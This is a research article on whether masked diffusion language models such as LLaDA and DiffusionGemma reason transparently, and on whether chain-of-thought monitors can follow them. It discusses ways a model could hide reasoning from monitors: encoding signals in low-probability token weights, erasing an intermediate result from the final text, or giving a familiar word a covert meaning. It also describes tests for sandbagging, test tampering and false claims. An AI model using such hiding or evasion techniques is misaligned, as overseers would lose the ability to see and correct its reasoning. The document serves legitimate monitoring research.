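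The tasks probably explain much of the contrast with the results of Yeom and colleagues. In arithmetic, the model needs the intermediate result to get the answer. The fact-checking prompt already contained the evidence, so the justification could add little information but could introduce mistakes, and the model had only about 48 tokens to write it. Devasier didn't delay a justification token for comparison, so some of the loss may come from disrupting the usual order of writing. In both experiments, the text affected the answer.

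Devasier also tested how the verdict and the justification influence each other. For the first test, he filled in the wrong verdict and let LLaDA write the justification. In 44% of cases, the model wrote a justification that supported the correct verdict instead. In the other 56%, it defended the wrong verdict or made some other error, usually through faulty logic (37%) or invented facts (13%). Another language model sorted the justifications into these categories.

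For the second test, Devasier gave the model those justifications and left only the verdict blank, after masking words such as "true" and "refuted" that would give it away. The model chose the correct verdict 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% with justifications written by human annotators. One claim correctly stated that Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the US Supreme Court was on 26 October 2020. The evidence confirmed her appointment but gave no date. In its justification, LLaDA made up a date in September and wrote that the claim had the date wrong. It then rejected the claim.

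These figures show that the justification strongly influences the verdict, but they don't measure that influence cleanly. Some of the supposedly bad justifications supported the correct verdict, so a model that followed them would have answered correctly. The masking also left words like "hoax" in place, which made false claims easier to recognise. Accuracy with the model's own justifications was 73.4% on false claims but only 17.2% on true ones.

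Reasoning that a model writes to fit a known answer can be useful. Horvitz and colleagues filled in the correct answers to GSM8K problems and had LLaDA write the reasoning. In one problem, a woman runs at 6 miles per hour for 20 minutes and then walks at 2 miles per hour for 30 minutes. On its own, LLaDA wrote that she walked 2 miles and gave a total of 4. When given the correct total of 3, it wrote that she walked 1 mile. Training the base version of LLaDA on reasoning produced this way improved its accuracy by 14.9%, compared with 13.4% for training on reasoning written by people.

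Readers therefore can't tell from the quality of the finished text whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or started from it. The model may have written sound reasoning steps after it wrote the answer, or reached the answer through faulty ones.

### Asking for the answer first

Researchers can also ask for a different order on the page. Yu and colleagues compared prompts that put the reasoning first with prompts that put the answer first, using their problems about numbers hidden in irrelevant text. They tested LLaDA with two orders of writing, along with Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model:

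| Model and order of writing | Reasoning printed first | Answer printed first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, most confident tokens first | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% |

Qwen scored by far the highest when it could reason first, but the lowest when it had to start with the answer. LLaDA's score fell much less because it could leave the answer blank and fill in other text first. On GSM8K, putting the answer first cut Dream's score by about 46%, a larger drop than LLaDA's. This may again be because Dream began as an autoregressive model.

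Yu and colleagues conclude that hard answers can settle after the reasoning even when they appear before it in the output. In (X + Y) × Z problems, the accuracy of LLaDA's leading answer rose from about 25% at step 20 to about 35% by the end, and much of the rise came after the model had identified the three numbers. In the easier X + Y − Z problems, accuracy stayed at about 55% after step 20. They suggest that finding the answer to these problems looked about as easy as finding the numbers, so nothing clearly led the sampler to leave the answer until later.

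The answer timings here are quite similar to those behind the finding that LLaDA often commits its answer first, although the two results seem contradictory. On MATH-500, when the answer came first in LLaDA's text, the model committed it at steps 49 to 73 of 256 on average, depending on difficulty, or 19% to 29% of the way through. In the tests by Yeom and colleagues, where the answer was at the end of a canvas twice as long, the median was 23%. A model that has to write its answer first would commit it sooner, but these answers still came early compared with the rest of the text. At one token per step, at least 70% of the canvas was still blank at that point, although some of those positions may have ended up as padding.

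The effect of difficulty also depends on whether researchers measure the answer's timing in steps or relative to the reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that answers to harder problems came at later steps. Yeom and colleagues found that answers to harder problems were more likely to come before the reasoning, with the share rising from 36.4% at the easiest level of MATH-500 to 92.2% at the hardest. Both findings can be true if harder problems delay the reasoning more than they delay the answer.

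### What the model computes at blank positions

LLaDA did better than Qwen when the answer had to be printed before the reasoning. This was true even when LLaDA had to write strictly from left to right, and so fixed its answer before it had written any reasoning. This may be because LLaDA can calculate at the blank positions after the answer and use the results in the same pass.

*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) tested whether blank positions help in this way. In an ordinary masked diffusion model, all positions exchange information through attention, including the blank ones. In the ferry ticket problem, the model could begin to work out 288 and 60 at two blank positions, and later layers could use both to predict the total at a third. The sampler might then write only the total and discard the other two predictions. The paper calls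 such positions latent tokens, because the model makes predictions for them but doesn't fill them in that step.

They trained a second kind of model in which blank positions can't draw on one another. Each blank could use only the finished tokens and itself. Both kinds wrote one token per step, starting with the most confident:

| Task | Blanks exchange information | Blanks are isolated |
|---|---|---|
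| Sudoku | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 96.9% | 71.5% |
| Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic) | 27.3% | 18.4% |

The isolated version processed about half as many tokens, so it needed less compute, but it was clearly less accurate. He and colleagues then used a third design that let them vary the number of blanks the model could use without retraining it. Accuracy on the puzzles generally rose with the number of blanks. On ordinary English text, perplexity (lower is better) fell from about 48 to 40, compared with 36 for a standard diffusion model.

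Latent tokens can help autoregressive models too. He et al. gave a left-to-right model blank positions after the current token and trained it to predict their contents. Its score on Sudoku puzzles rose from 5.5% to 53.6%. When they added the blanks but trained the model to predict only the next token, adding more blanks made performance worse. Extra room for calculation therefore isn't enough, and the blanks help because the model learns to predict what belongs in them.

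These models have at most about 92 million parameters, roughly a hundredth of LLaDA's size, and most of the tasks are puzzles. Still, when LaViDa settles on an answer with 98% of the reasoning area unwritten, it may already have used those positions for computation. Any such computation would be lost at the end of the pass unless the sampler wrote down a result.

### What the printed order tells a reader

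An autoregressive model writes a word like "therefore" after the reasons and before the conclusion, but a masked diffusion model may write it last. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Flexibility Trap* that LLaDA tends to skip words such as "therefore", "thus" and "since" and fill them in later. The model is uncertain about these words because they come at points where an argument could go several ways. By the time it returns to them, the text on both sides leaves few words that fit. The word then joins two statements already written, and may not reflect a step the model took to get from one to the other.

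This habit also makes the model explore fewer solutions. Ni and colleagues had LLaDA try each HumanEval problem 1,024 times, either from left to right or choosing its own order within blocks of 32. It solved 21.3% of the problems only when writing from left to right, and 0.6% only when choosing its own order. For a single attempt, choosing its own order was often as good or better.

A sentence near the top of the page is still likely to have been written before one near the bottom, although a short answer can be written before the text above it. *From Interface to Inference* (2026) argues that samplers which favour confident predictions tend to drift back towards writing from left to right, because the next few words are usually the easiest to predict. Horvitz and colleagues found that LLaDA wrote nearly half of its GSM8K tokens in that order.

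In a short reply from LLaDA, a sampler that delays the answer can ensure that the reasoning is written first, so nobody has to check a recording. The delay experiments show that the written reasoning can change the answer, but not that it contains everything the model used to reach that answer.

Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters that write a whole reply on one canvas and can't revise a committed token. An early answer constrains DiffusionGemma less, because the model can still revise it within the canvas. If a reply spans several canvases and ends with the answer, DiffusionGemma must have written the reasoning in the earlier canvases before the answer. Within the last canvas, it could still have written the answer before the sentences above it.

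## What passes between denoising steps in DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma usually runs its network over a canvas about 12 times before the text is final. How much of the reasoning a person can follow depends on what each of these steps passes to the next. In June 2026, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that people can read most of what passes between steps, but can't always tell from it how the model got from one draft to the next.

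### Draft tokens and self-conditioning vectors

The draft is the first thing each step passes to the next. It has one token at each of the 256 positions. Anyone can read it, but in the early steps many of its tokens are random. If the sampler rejects "tide" in the ferry sentence, the draft passed to the next step might have "violin" in its place.

The second is a set of self-conditioning vectors, one per position, which keep what the draft has lost. Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. For each position *i*, the model averages all these embeddings, weighting each by the probability it has just given that token:

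$$s_i = \sum_{v} p_i(v)\, e_v$$

Here $e_v$ is the embedding of token *v*, and $p_i(v)$ is its probability after the sampler's usual sharpening. If the model gives "tide" 60%, "water" 30% and "sea" 10%, the vector is

$$s = 0.6\,e_{\text{tide}} + 0.3\,e_{\text{water}} + 0.1\,e_{\text{sea}}$$

In the next step, a small extra network transforms this vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token in the draft, here "violin". The first step has no earlier predictions, so its vectors are all zero.

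The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes the vectors as partly making up for predicting every position separately, because in the next step the model can use the leading candidates at all the other positions when it predicts each one.

The sharpening removes little of this information in a typical run. The temperature falls from 0.8 towards 0.4 over 48 steps, so a run that ends after 12 steps never goes below about 0.7. At that temperature, a 60–40 split between two words becomes 64–36, so the second word still has a large share of the vector.

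A person can't read a vector directly, but these vectors may be easier to interpret than most because each one is a weighted average of the embeddings of known tokens. By contrast, COCONUT, an experimental design from Meta, feeds the network's raw internal state back into its first layer, and that state doesn't have to correspond to words. But each of DiffusionGemma's averages has about 262,000 weights, so a model could in principle encode information in tiny differences between the weights of very unlikely tokens, which people would be unlikely to check.

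### Opaque serial depth

If people can't read the vectors, the model can do a lot of computation between one readable text and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through a state that people can read.

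To calculate the depth, researchers break the network down into simple operations that each take at most two numbers, such as addition or multiplication, and count the operations along the longest path from input to output. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add their sums.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output:

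| Part | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | One multiplication, one activation function | 2 |
| Second layer | One multiplication, two rounds of addition, one activation function | 4 |
| Output | One multiplication, two rounds of addition | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

There are many ways to arrange the same calculation, so the definition uses the shallowest one:

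$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

*C* stands for any circuit of reasonable size that computes the function *f*, and *P* for any path through it. The size limit rules out an enormous lookup table, which could give every answer with very little depth. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, so researchers measure the depth of a circuit they know works and report it as an upper limit.

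Measuring the longest opaque path also requires deciding which states count as readable, because the path length resets to zero at each one. In an autoregressive model every written token counts as readable, so the longest opaque path is a single forward pass, however long the chain of thought. This quantifies the structural argument for monitoring, because any chain of dependent steps longer than one forward pass has to go through the text.

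For DiffusionGemma, the result depends almost entirely on whether the draft and the vectors count as readable. Engels and colleagues calculated these upper limits for a text of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the intermediate state is readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if it is unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

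The last row assumes the sampler uses all 48 steps. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the depth roughly seven to ten times Gemma 4's. The depth count restarts with each new canvas because only finished text passes from one canvas to the next.

These ratios are inexact because the software that produced them overstates the depth of both Gemma 4 26B A4B and DiffusionGemma. It gives the dense Gemma 4 31B a depth of only 13,750, well below the figure for the 26B mixture-of-experts model. Engels and colleagues explain that the mixture-of-experts code sorts tokens by expert and later puts them back in order, which the software counts as depth even though the sorting only makes the code run faster. Nobody has published the ratio without the sorting. The number of steps would still be the largest factor in it, because an unreadable state lets the model build each pass on the one before.

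### Keeping only the most likely tokens

To find out whether the intermediate state is readable, Engels and colleagues removed the parts of the vectors that a person would have trouble reading and checked whether the model still worked. At every position and in every step, they kept the probabilities of a few leading tokens and divided the rest equally among all the other tokens. They tried two main rules:

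- Keep the eight most likely tokens.
- Keep every token with a probability above a cutoff, such as 3%.

Suppose the model gives "tide" 60%, "water" 30%, "sea" 6% and "ice" 2%, with the last 2% scattered over thousands of other tokens. The 3% rule keeps the first three. It then divides the remaining 4% equally among the other 262,000 or so tokens, "ice" included. The new vector is

$$s' = 0.6\,e_{\text{tide}} + 0.3\,e_{\text{water}} + 0.06\,e_{\text{sea}} + 0.04\,\bar{e}$$

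where $\bar{e}$ is the average embedding of all the other tokens. That average is practically the same at every position, so the unlikely tokens can no longer carry a message, except through their total share.

With reasoning turned on, the restricted model matched the unmodified model's scores on two coding benchmarks (Natural2Code and LiveCodeBench), GPQA, and problems from mathematics competitions when it kept eight tokens per position or used the 3% cutoff. Keeping fewer tokens or raising the cutoff tended to lower the scores.

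DiffusionGemma can therefore do without the hard-to-read part of its vectors, at least on these tasks. The unmodified model may still use that part, but an operator worried about this could always run the restricted version, apparently without losing accuracy.

Even the restricted vectors keep the exact probabilities of the leading tokens, so "tide" at 60% and "tide" at 45% give the next step different inputs. A monitor would need to see the percentages as well as the words, and might not know what a small difference in percentage meant.

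The benchmark scores are also averages, so they might hardly change if the restricted model failed on a few unusual problems. Those problems would matter most for monitoring. Engels and colleagues list as an open question whether the restricted model fails on particular problems.

The method reads the model's state only between steps. Engels and colleagues also tried the logit lens, which translates a network's internal vectors into likely tokens partway through a pass, but struggled to make it work. The computation within a single pass is therefore about as hard to read as in any other large language model.

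### What the remaining tokens were

A short list of tokens is useful to a reader only if the tokens make sense. Engels and colleagues therefore generated replies to 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Each reply had up to 1,024 tokens, and they ran all 48 steps on every canvas. They took the tokens that each rule kept and put each one in the first category that fitted:

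| Category | What the token matches |
|---|---|
| Final token | The finished text at the same position |
| Adjacent token | The finished text up to ten positions away |
| Similar to final | One of the 50 tokens closest in meaning to the final token |
| Similar to adjacent | One of the 50 tokens closest in meaning to a final token nearby |
| Other | None of these |

They judged closeness in meaning by comparing embeddings, and they left out positions that ended up as padding.

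Under the 3% rule, more than 85% of the tokens fell into the first four categories, even in the first few steps. Most of what the model passes on therefore seems to consist of guesses about the text it is about to write.

The categories are broad, but chance can't explain this result. They include the final tokens at the position itself and the ten positions on either side, plus 50 similar tokens for each of those 21. That is at most 1,071 of about 262,000 tokens, so a token drawn at random would match about 0.4% of the time. Very common tokens are an exception, since a comma or "the" will match in almost any stretch of English.

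The top-eight rule left far more tokens in the "other" category, especially in the later steps. By then the model is often almost certain of one token, but the rule still keeps seven more. If the leading token has 99.9% of the probability, the other seven share at most 0.1% and may be close to arbitrary. Engels and colleagues think these tokens may well be noise, but can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning. The 3% rule drops them without lowering the benchmark scores, so it is the better choice for reading the drafts.

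A token in the "other" category may still be readable. Engels, McDougall and colleagues suggest in a post about the study, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, that some of these tokens belong to a different wording of the sentence, or are intermediate results that the model uses to reason.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If the model briefly writes a 3 to help with a calculation and the finished text has other digits nearby, the sorting would probably count the 3 as similar to one of them, so a step in the reasoning would look like a wrong guess. The 85% therefore measures how closely the candidates resemble the finished text, which is only a rough guide to how well a person would understand them.

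### How a reply takes shape

Engels and colleagues also tracked the most likely tokens at each position in individual replies, step by step. For one reply, they asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, the model assigned nearly 100% probability to padding at every position beyond 55, although its predictions for most of the words were still uncertain. The finished reply was 50 tokens long.

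The padding probabilities give an estimate of the length at any step. If $p^{(i)}$ is the probability that position *i* is padding, the expected length is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_{i} \left(1 - p^{(i)}\right)$$

For example, if the padding probabilities at six positions are 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1, the expected length is 3 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0, or 4.1 tokens. When the researchers asked for different numbers of sentences, the estimate was close to the final length after one step and almost perfect by step 2. An autoregressive model may also encode information about how long its answer will be, but it doesn't output a forecast that can be read directly.

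In another case, the prompt asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. By step 4 the leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps the model filled in the square roots of the two endpoints, and the answer changed to 8 with much higher confidence. The correct answer is 8, from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784. (Nine would be right if 400 itself counted.)

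The technical report's calculation whose correct answer is −25 followed the same pattern. DiffusionGemma's leading answer was first −1, the same mistake Gemma 4 made, then −15, and finally −25, the only one of the three that appears in the finished text. The whole reply took five steps.

The model doesn't always correct itself. Engels and colleagues saw runs in which it settled on an answer and the surrounding words before the reasoning had settled, and then had difficulty changing them. This was common when a different answer would have needed more or fewer tokens, because every later word would have had to move. Engels and colleagues suggest that the model can correct an answer only if it stays uncertain about that answer until the reasoning has settled.

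DiffusionGemma also writes programs out of order. When the researchers asked for a Python function that works on a list of integers, the model first wrote the function's name and the markers around the code, then the main loop, and finally the variables and comments, some of which appear above the loop. They saw this pattern with many coding prompts. Someone reading the program from top to bottom might assume that the model had planned the loop around the variables.

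### Words and sentences in several places

Sometimes the model settles on a word before it settles on the word's position, which Engels and colleagues call token smearing. When they asked the model for a function that checks whether brackets are balanced, the token "bracket" was a candidate at many neighbouring positions in the function's description in the early steps, and it later settled into its final places. Newlines spread out even further.

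Smearing is easy to interpret, because the same word at ten positions in a row is a clear sign of what the text will be about. Smearing became less common when each token depended on the one before. When the prompt asked for a Collatz sequence, in which a rule turns each number into the next, the model couldn't predict more than one number ahead, and the researchers saw no smearing.

Whole sentences can also overlap. In the question about square numbers, the model hadn't yet settled in step 3 on whether the answer would have one digit or two. The most likely two-digit answer was 12, and a second digit would push every later word one position to the right. The canvas therefore contained two versions of the sentence, with about equal probability. A simplified version might look like this:

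| Position | Two-digit version | One-digit version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | squares |
| 3 | squares | lie |
| 4 | lie | between |

By step 4 the model had settled on the one-digit version, and the other had almost disappeared.

A reader of the intermediate state sees both candidates at each position, but the probabilities don't show which candidates belong together. This problem, which arose in sampling with the pairs "New York" and "Mexico City", also affects monitoring. The two versions here are easy to separate because they are the same sentence shifted by one position. It would be much harder if they expressed different ideas, or if there were five.

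Engels and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, because the model seems able to hold several multi-word alternatives and choose between them later. In the clear examples so far, the alternatives differ only in spacing. The researchers suspect that the model can also hold two sentences with different meanings at once, but they looked and found no convincing case.

### A number missing from the finished text

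In all of these examples, the finished text is a fairly good guide to what happened. To find a case where it isn't, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence, and to replace the last digit of any number ending in 3 with "Gold".

With ordinary Fibonacci numbers, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 would become 2, Gold, 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. This is difficult because the model needs the 3 to calculate 5 and 8, but isn't allowed to leave it in the text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an autoregressive model, couldn't do the task without a chain of thought.

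DiffusionGemma often wrote the 3 first, filled in the numbers that followed, and changed the 3 to "Gold" once those numbers had stopped changing. At other times "Gold" remained the second or third candidate and never replaced the 3, perhaps because the model had become too confident in the digit early on.

When DiffusionGemma succeeds, the token "3" that it used to get the right result is easy to find in the intermediate drafts but absent from the finished text. An autoregressive model can do something similar inside a single forward pass, but it can't write the 3 down, use it in later passes and then delete it.

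The replacement is harmless in this example because the prompt asked for it, so anyone who has read the prompt can work out what "Gold" stands for. But the same process could remove a step that would be useful for monitoring. Engels and colleagues conclude that monitoring could in principle require access to the intermediate states, although in their tests a monitor given only the finished text did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4.

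They also don't know how common these behaviours are, because they chose prompts likely to produce them and followed only a few runs in detail.

### Readable drafts and an unexplained process

Engels and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. A model has variable transparency if people can understand a snapshot of its state, and algorithmic transparency if they can use such snapshots to reconstruct how it reached its output.

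Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a simple example of the difference. If one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next contains "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model's best guess has changed, but not why.

Chains of thought from autoregressive models usually offer both kinds of transparency, because these models imitate the way people write out their reasoning. A reader also knows exactly which text came before each token. In a diffusion canvas, all 256 positions can influence one another in every step, so if a number changes in step 6, the cause could be a word earlier or later in the draft, a candidate that appeared only in the vectors, or a calculation inside the pass.

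The case studies narrow this down in some runs, but they rely on the order in which the candidates changed. In the "Gold" example, the researchers infer that the later numbers depended on the 3. A stronger test would remove the 3 partway through a run and check whether those numbers came out wrong. The researchers suggest experiments of this kind for future work, swapping internal states between runs to trace cause and effect.

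The technical report, published two months later, is more optimistic. It states that the vectors can be translated into readable tokens, "preserving the model's algorithmic transparency", and cites Engels and colleagues and Asaria and colleagues in support. Engels and colleagues' study supports the claim about readable tokens, but they write in their post that they still consider DiffusionGemma less algorithmically transparent than comparable autoregressive models. Asaria and colleagues studied when the sampler accepts tokens and didn't examine the vectors.

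The wording may be a mix-up of the two terms, since "variable transparency" would have fitted the evidence. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the report for a safety decision, because a monitor that can read every draft may detect that an answer changed but still be unable to tell whether the model was correcting a mistake or changed it for another reason.

### Does a mixture of words count as readable?

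Researchers also disagree about whether the vectors are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered a similar design for autoregressive models, in which the chain of thought passes on the probabilities of all tokens instead of a single chosen token. They judged this readable because it is still made of tokens and the training is unchanged. They said it could be much harder to use because it can hold so many combinations. But they also cited evidence that only a few lines of reasoning matter in practice.

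Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, take the opposite view. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and want a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. Under their rule, a state counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code.
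- Later changes haven't added new kinds of output that lack a meaning from that training.
- The model still treats the output as the same kind of material.

LLaDA and Dream meet these conditions because they pass on only tokens and blanks. DiffusionGemma doesn't, because it passes on a vector that can mix several tokens at one position, such as 60% "tide" and 30% "water", and ordinary text never contains such a mixture. Sheffield and colleagues therefore classify it as a model with high opaque serial depth. Keeping only eight tokens per position wouldn't change this, since the vector would still be a mixture.

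Redwood's rule classifies a model by what its design makes possible, so no finding about a trained model can change the classification. Engels and colleagues instead measured what DiffusionGemma needs, which makes their results the better evidence about the current model. The rule is still a reasonable warning about a larger successor that nobody has trained yet.

The training method also affects whether drafts are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect diffusion models' drafts to be readable because training usually applies a single denoising step and compares the result with real text. They warn that if training ran several steps before the comparison, the earlier steps could learn to produce whatever most helped the later ones, even if people couldn't read it.

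DiffusionGemma's training falls in between. In its first stage, the model learned to predict real text from a noisy canvas and self-conditioning vectors. Google's public fine-tuning toolkit calculates those vectors in an earlier pass for half the examples and sets them to zero for the rest. The second stage is further from the ideal, because the model learned from complete multi-step runs and was rewarded for good answers. This somewhat favors useful intermediate states, whether or not people can read them.

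Sheffield and colleagues think the work of Engels and colleagues is worthwhile, but doubt that methods like theirs can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and expect them to work less well on larger models. They also suspect that diffusion models will reason less legibly even when they pass only tokens from one step to the next, because so much of the text changes at once. They considered adding a limit on how much a model may write per pass. They think one sentence would be fine and 10,000 tokens would be concerning. DiffusionGemma's 256 tokens, or several sentences, fall between the two.

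### How far the result may carry over

Engels and colleagues say it is unclear whether diffusion models in general are this readable. DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from token embeddings, which keeps them close to words, but a future model might pass on something less restricted. DiffusionGemma also began as an autoregressive model that had learned to reason in ordinary language. More reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer could weaken that tendency and make the intermediate states much harder to read.

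The 256-token canvas also means that any long piece of reasoning has to pass through finished text many times. If the canvas held several thousand tokens, the model could work through a whole problem before fixing any words, and the finished text might show much less of how it reached its answer.

Engels and colleagues caution that even ordinary written reasoning can mislead, and that the risk is greater when researchers translate vectors into words and call the result interpretable. The model might use a familiar word in an unfamiliar way. If it used "tide" to pass unrelated information between steps, a reader would still see a sensible guess for a sentence about a ferry, and neither the 3% rule nor the sorting would catch it.

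DiffusionGemma had no incentive to hide anything in these experiments. Engels and colleagues propose training a version that reasons strategically between steps and keeps that reasoning out of its final answer. Researchers could then test whether their methods detect reasoning they already know is there.

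## Tests of whether a monitor can use what it reads

A readable chain of thought helps with safety only if a monitor can use it to find out what the model is doing. Engels and colleagues tested whether a monitor could do this for DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, using a public set of tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. In these tests, the monitor reads a model's response and tries to infer something about the model's behaviour that the researchers already know.

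### Three kinds of test and one score

In an intervention test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a change to the prompt, such as a hint that gives away an answer. If the hint makes the model give that answer more often, the monitor should be able to tell from the response that the hint influenced it.

A process test uses problems with only a few known routes to the solution, for example through a particular theorem. The monitor has to find evidence of one of those routes.

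In an outcome-property test, the result alone proves that the model did a particular thing. For example, if a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes the checks, the model must have tampered with them. The monitor looks for signs of this tampering.

The score, called g-mean², is the product of two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains:

$$g\text{-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

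TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of cases without the property that the monitor does not flag. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 runs in which a model cheated and 10 of 100 honest runs, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of the runs at random scores 0.25.

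Intervention tests need a more complicated version, because a model may give the hinted answer without using the hint. Suppose it gives that answer in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and in 18 of 30 with it. On these figures the hint caused at least 12 of the 18 answers, but nobody can tell which 12. The formula in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore requires the monitor to flag only that share:

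$$\text{TPR}_{\text{mc}} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{share of hinted answers that the monitor flags}}{\text{share of hinted answers due to the hint}}\right)$$

If the monitor flags 9 of the 18, this gives 0.5 / 0.67 = 0.75. The true negative rate is the geometric mean of two rates, one for the runs without the hint and one for the runs in which the model saw the hint but gave another answer. If the monitor wrongly flags 3 of the 30 runs in the first group and 3 of the 12 in the second, the two rates are 0.9 and 0.75, and the true negative rate is 0.82. The final score is 0.75 × 0.82, or about 0.62.

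This version of the score is lenient. A monitor that flagged any 12 of the 18 hinted answers would get a perfect detection score, even if the model would have given some of those 12 without the hint. False alarms on such answers don't lower the true negative rate either, because that rate excludes every hinted answer given with the hint present. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) concludes that the score isn't a fully causal measure of hits and correct rejections.

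The score also means nothing if the hint has no effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) addresses this problem in the same public tests, which the developers ran on their own model. They sampled 30 responses per question with the intervention and 30 without. They used some of these to find the questions on which the intervention works and calculated the score from the rest, because using the same responses for both would favour questions where the effect looked large by chance. They gave no score for a test if fewer than 10% of its questions showed a reliable effect.

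### What DiffusionGemma's result covers

Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 are similarly monitorable. The monitor read only each model's finished reasoning and answer, not drafts or self-conditioning vectors, so the result is about ordinary chain-of-thought monitoring.

Only half of the 12 tests produced a comparison:

| Test | What the monitor has to detect | Compared |
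|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Use of a hint on a science question | Yes |
| GPQA Encoded | The same, with the hint in cipher | Yes |
| DAFT | Use of a hint on science and mathematics questions | Yes |
| AIME | Use of a hint on competition mathematics | No |
| Scruples, suggest wrong | Deference to a user who thinks the person in a story is in the wrong | Yes |
| Scruples, suggest right | Deference to a user who thinks the person is not in the wrong | No |
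| Scruples, first person | Leniency when the story is about the user | No |
| Memory Advice | Advice that depends on the user's demographic traits | No |
| WMDP Sandbagging | Deliberately wrong answers about weapons-related knowledge, under threat of deletion | No |
| Process AIME Math | The theorem a solution needs | Yes |
| Process GPQA Physics | The same, in physics | Yes |
| Flaky Tools | A false claim to have read a chart that wasn't there | No |

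In the five missing intervention tests, at least one of the two models didn't respond enough to the intervention. In the Flaky Tools test, the only outcome-property test in the public set, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so the monitor had nothing to detect. The tests for deliberate underperformance and lying about a task, which are the most relevant to dangerous behaviour, are among the missing tests. The remaining six show mainly that a monitor is about equally good at detecting a hint, a biased judgement or a theorem in both models.

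DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter reasoning than Gemma 4 on every test. Engels and colleagues couldn't correct for this, because developers can't set a reasoning budget for either model. Guan and colleagues had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so its shorter reasoning probably lowered DiffusionGemma's scores.

A more serious limitation is that the responses ran over many canvases, and only finished text passes from one canvas to the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the result. They think monitorability could be much lower within a single canvas, where the model has more freedom in how it reaches its answer. None of the tests covered reasoning short enough to fit in one canvas.

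They suggest new tests in which the model reasons in fewer than 256 tokens. Gemma 4 would need the same limit for a fair comparison, since short reasoning is harder to monitor in any model. The question will become more important if developers make canvases longer, because a model could then fit complicated reasoning into a single canvas.

### What a monitor could learn from drafts

The drafts might make up for some of this. Engels and colleagues suggest giving the monitor the most likely tokens from each denoising step, which they think could make a diffusion model easier to monitor than a similar autoregressive one. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this. The most substantial response to their study seems to be from Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research.

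Drafts can show text that the model later removed, like the 3 that DiffusionGemma replaced with "Gold", whereas a chain of thought shows only what the model finally wrote. Drafts also show the order in which the text formed, so a monitor could see whether a model wrote its answer before its reasoning. Engels and colleagues point out that if an answer settles after one step and the model then takes many steps to write a convincing explanation, it probably reached the answer in a simpler way than the explanation suggests.

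Drafts may also contain early signs of a refusal. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tracked the candidates at each step as LLaDA and Dream responded to harmful prompts. These signs were concentrated in the early steps and at the beginning of the response. When the researchers made the sampler commit to refusals that persisted, attacks succeeded less often. A refusal that formed and then disappeared would be a reason to check the finished answer, but the researchers didn't test a monitor that does this.

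*D²-Monitor* (2026) describes a safety monitor that follows a diffusion model through its denoising steps. The monitor uses vectors from inside the network to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, so the paper doesn't show whether a monitor could interpret draft text.

More information could also make a monitor worse. If "delete" is briefly a candidate with a probability of 5%, that is weak evidence of the model's intent, and a monitor that flagged every such word would raise many false alarms. Researchers could run the same tests with and without the drafts and compare the g-mean² scores to see whether the extra detections were worth the extra false alarms.

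### What reading the drafts would cost

DiffusionGemma's average AIME answer has 6,445 tokens and takes about 390 passes. Each pass covers 256 positions, so a monitor that read the leading candidate at every position after every pass would read

$$390 \times 256 \approx 100{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

The drafts come to 100,000 tokens, roughly 16 times the length of the finished text. Reading the eight leading candidates at each position would raise that to 800,000 tokens. At Mercury 3's list prices, reading 100,000 tokens costs 2 cents, while writing the answer costs less than half a cent. If the monitor has to finish before the user sees the answer, it could also use up much of the time that diffusion saves.

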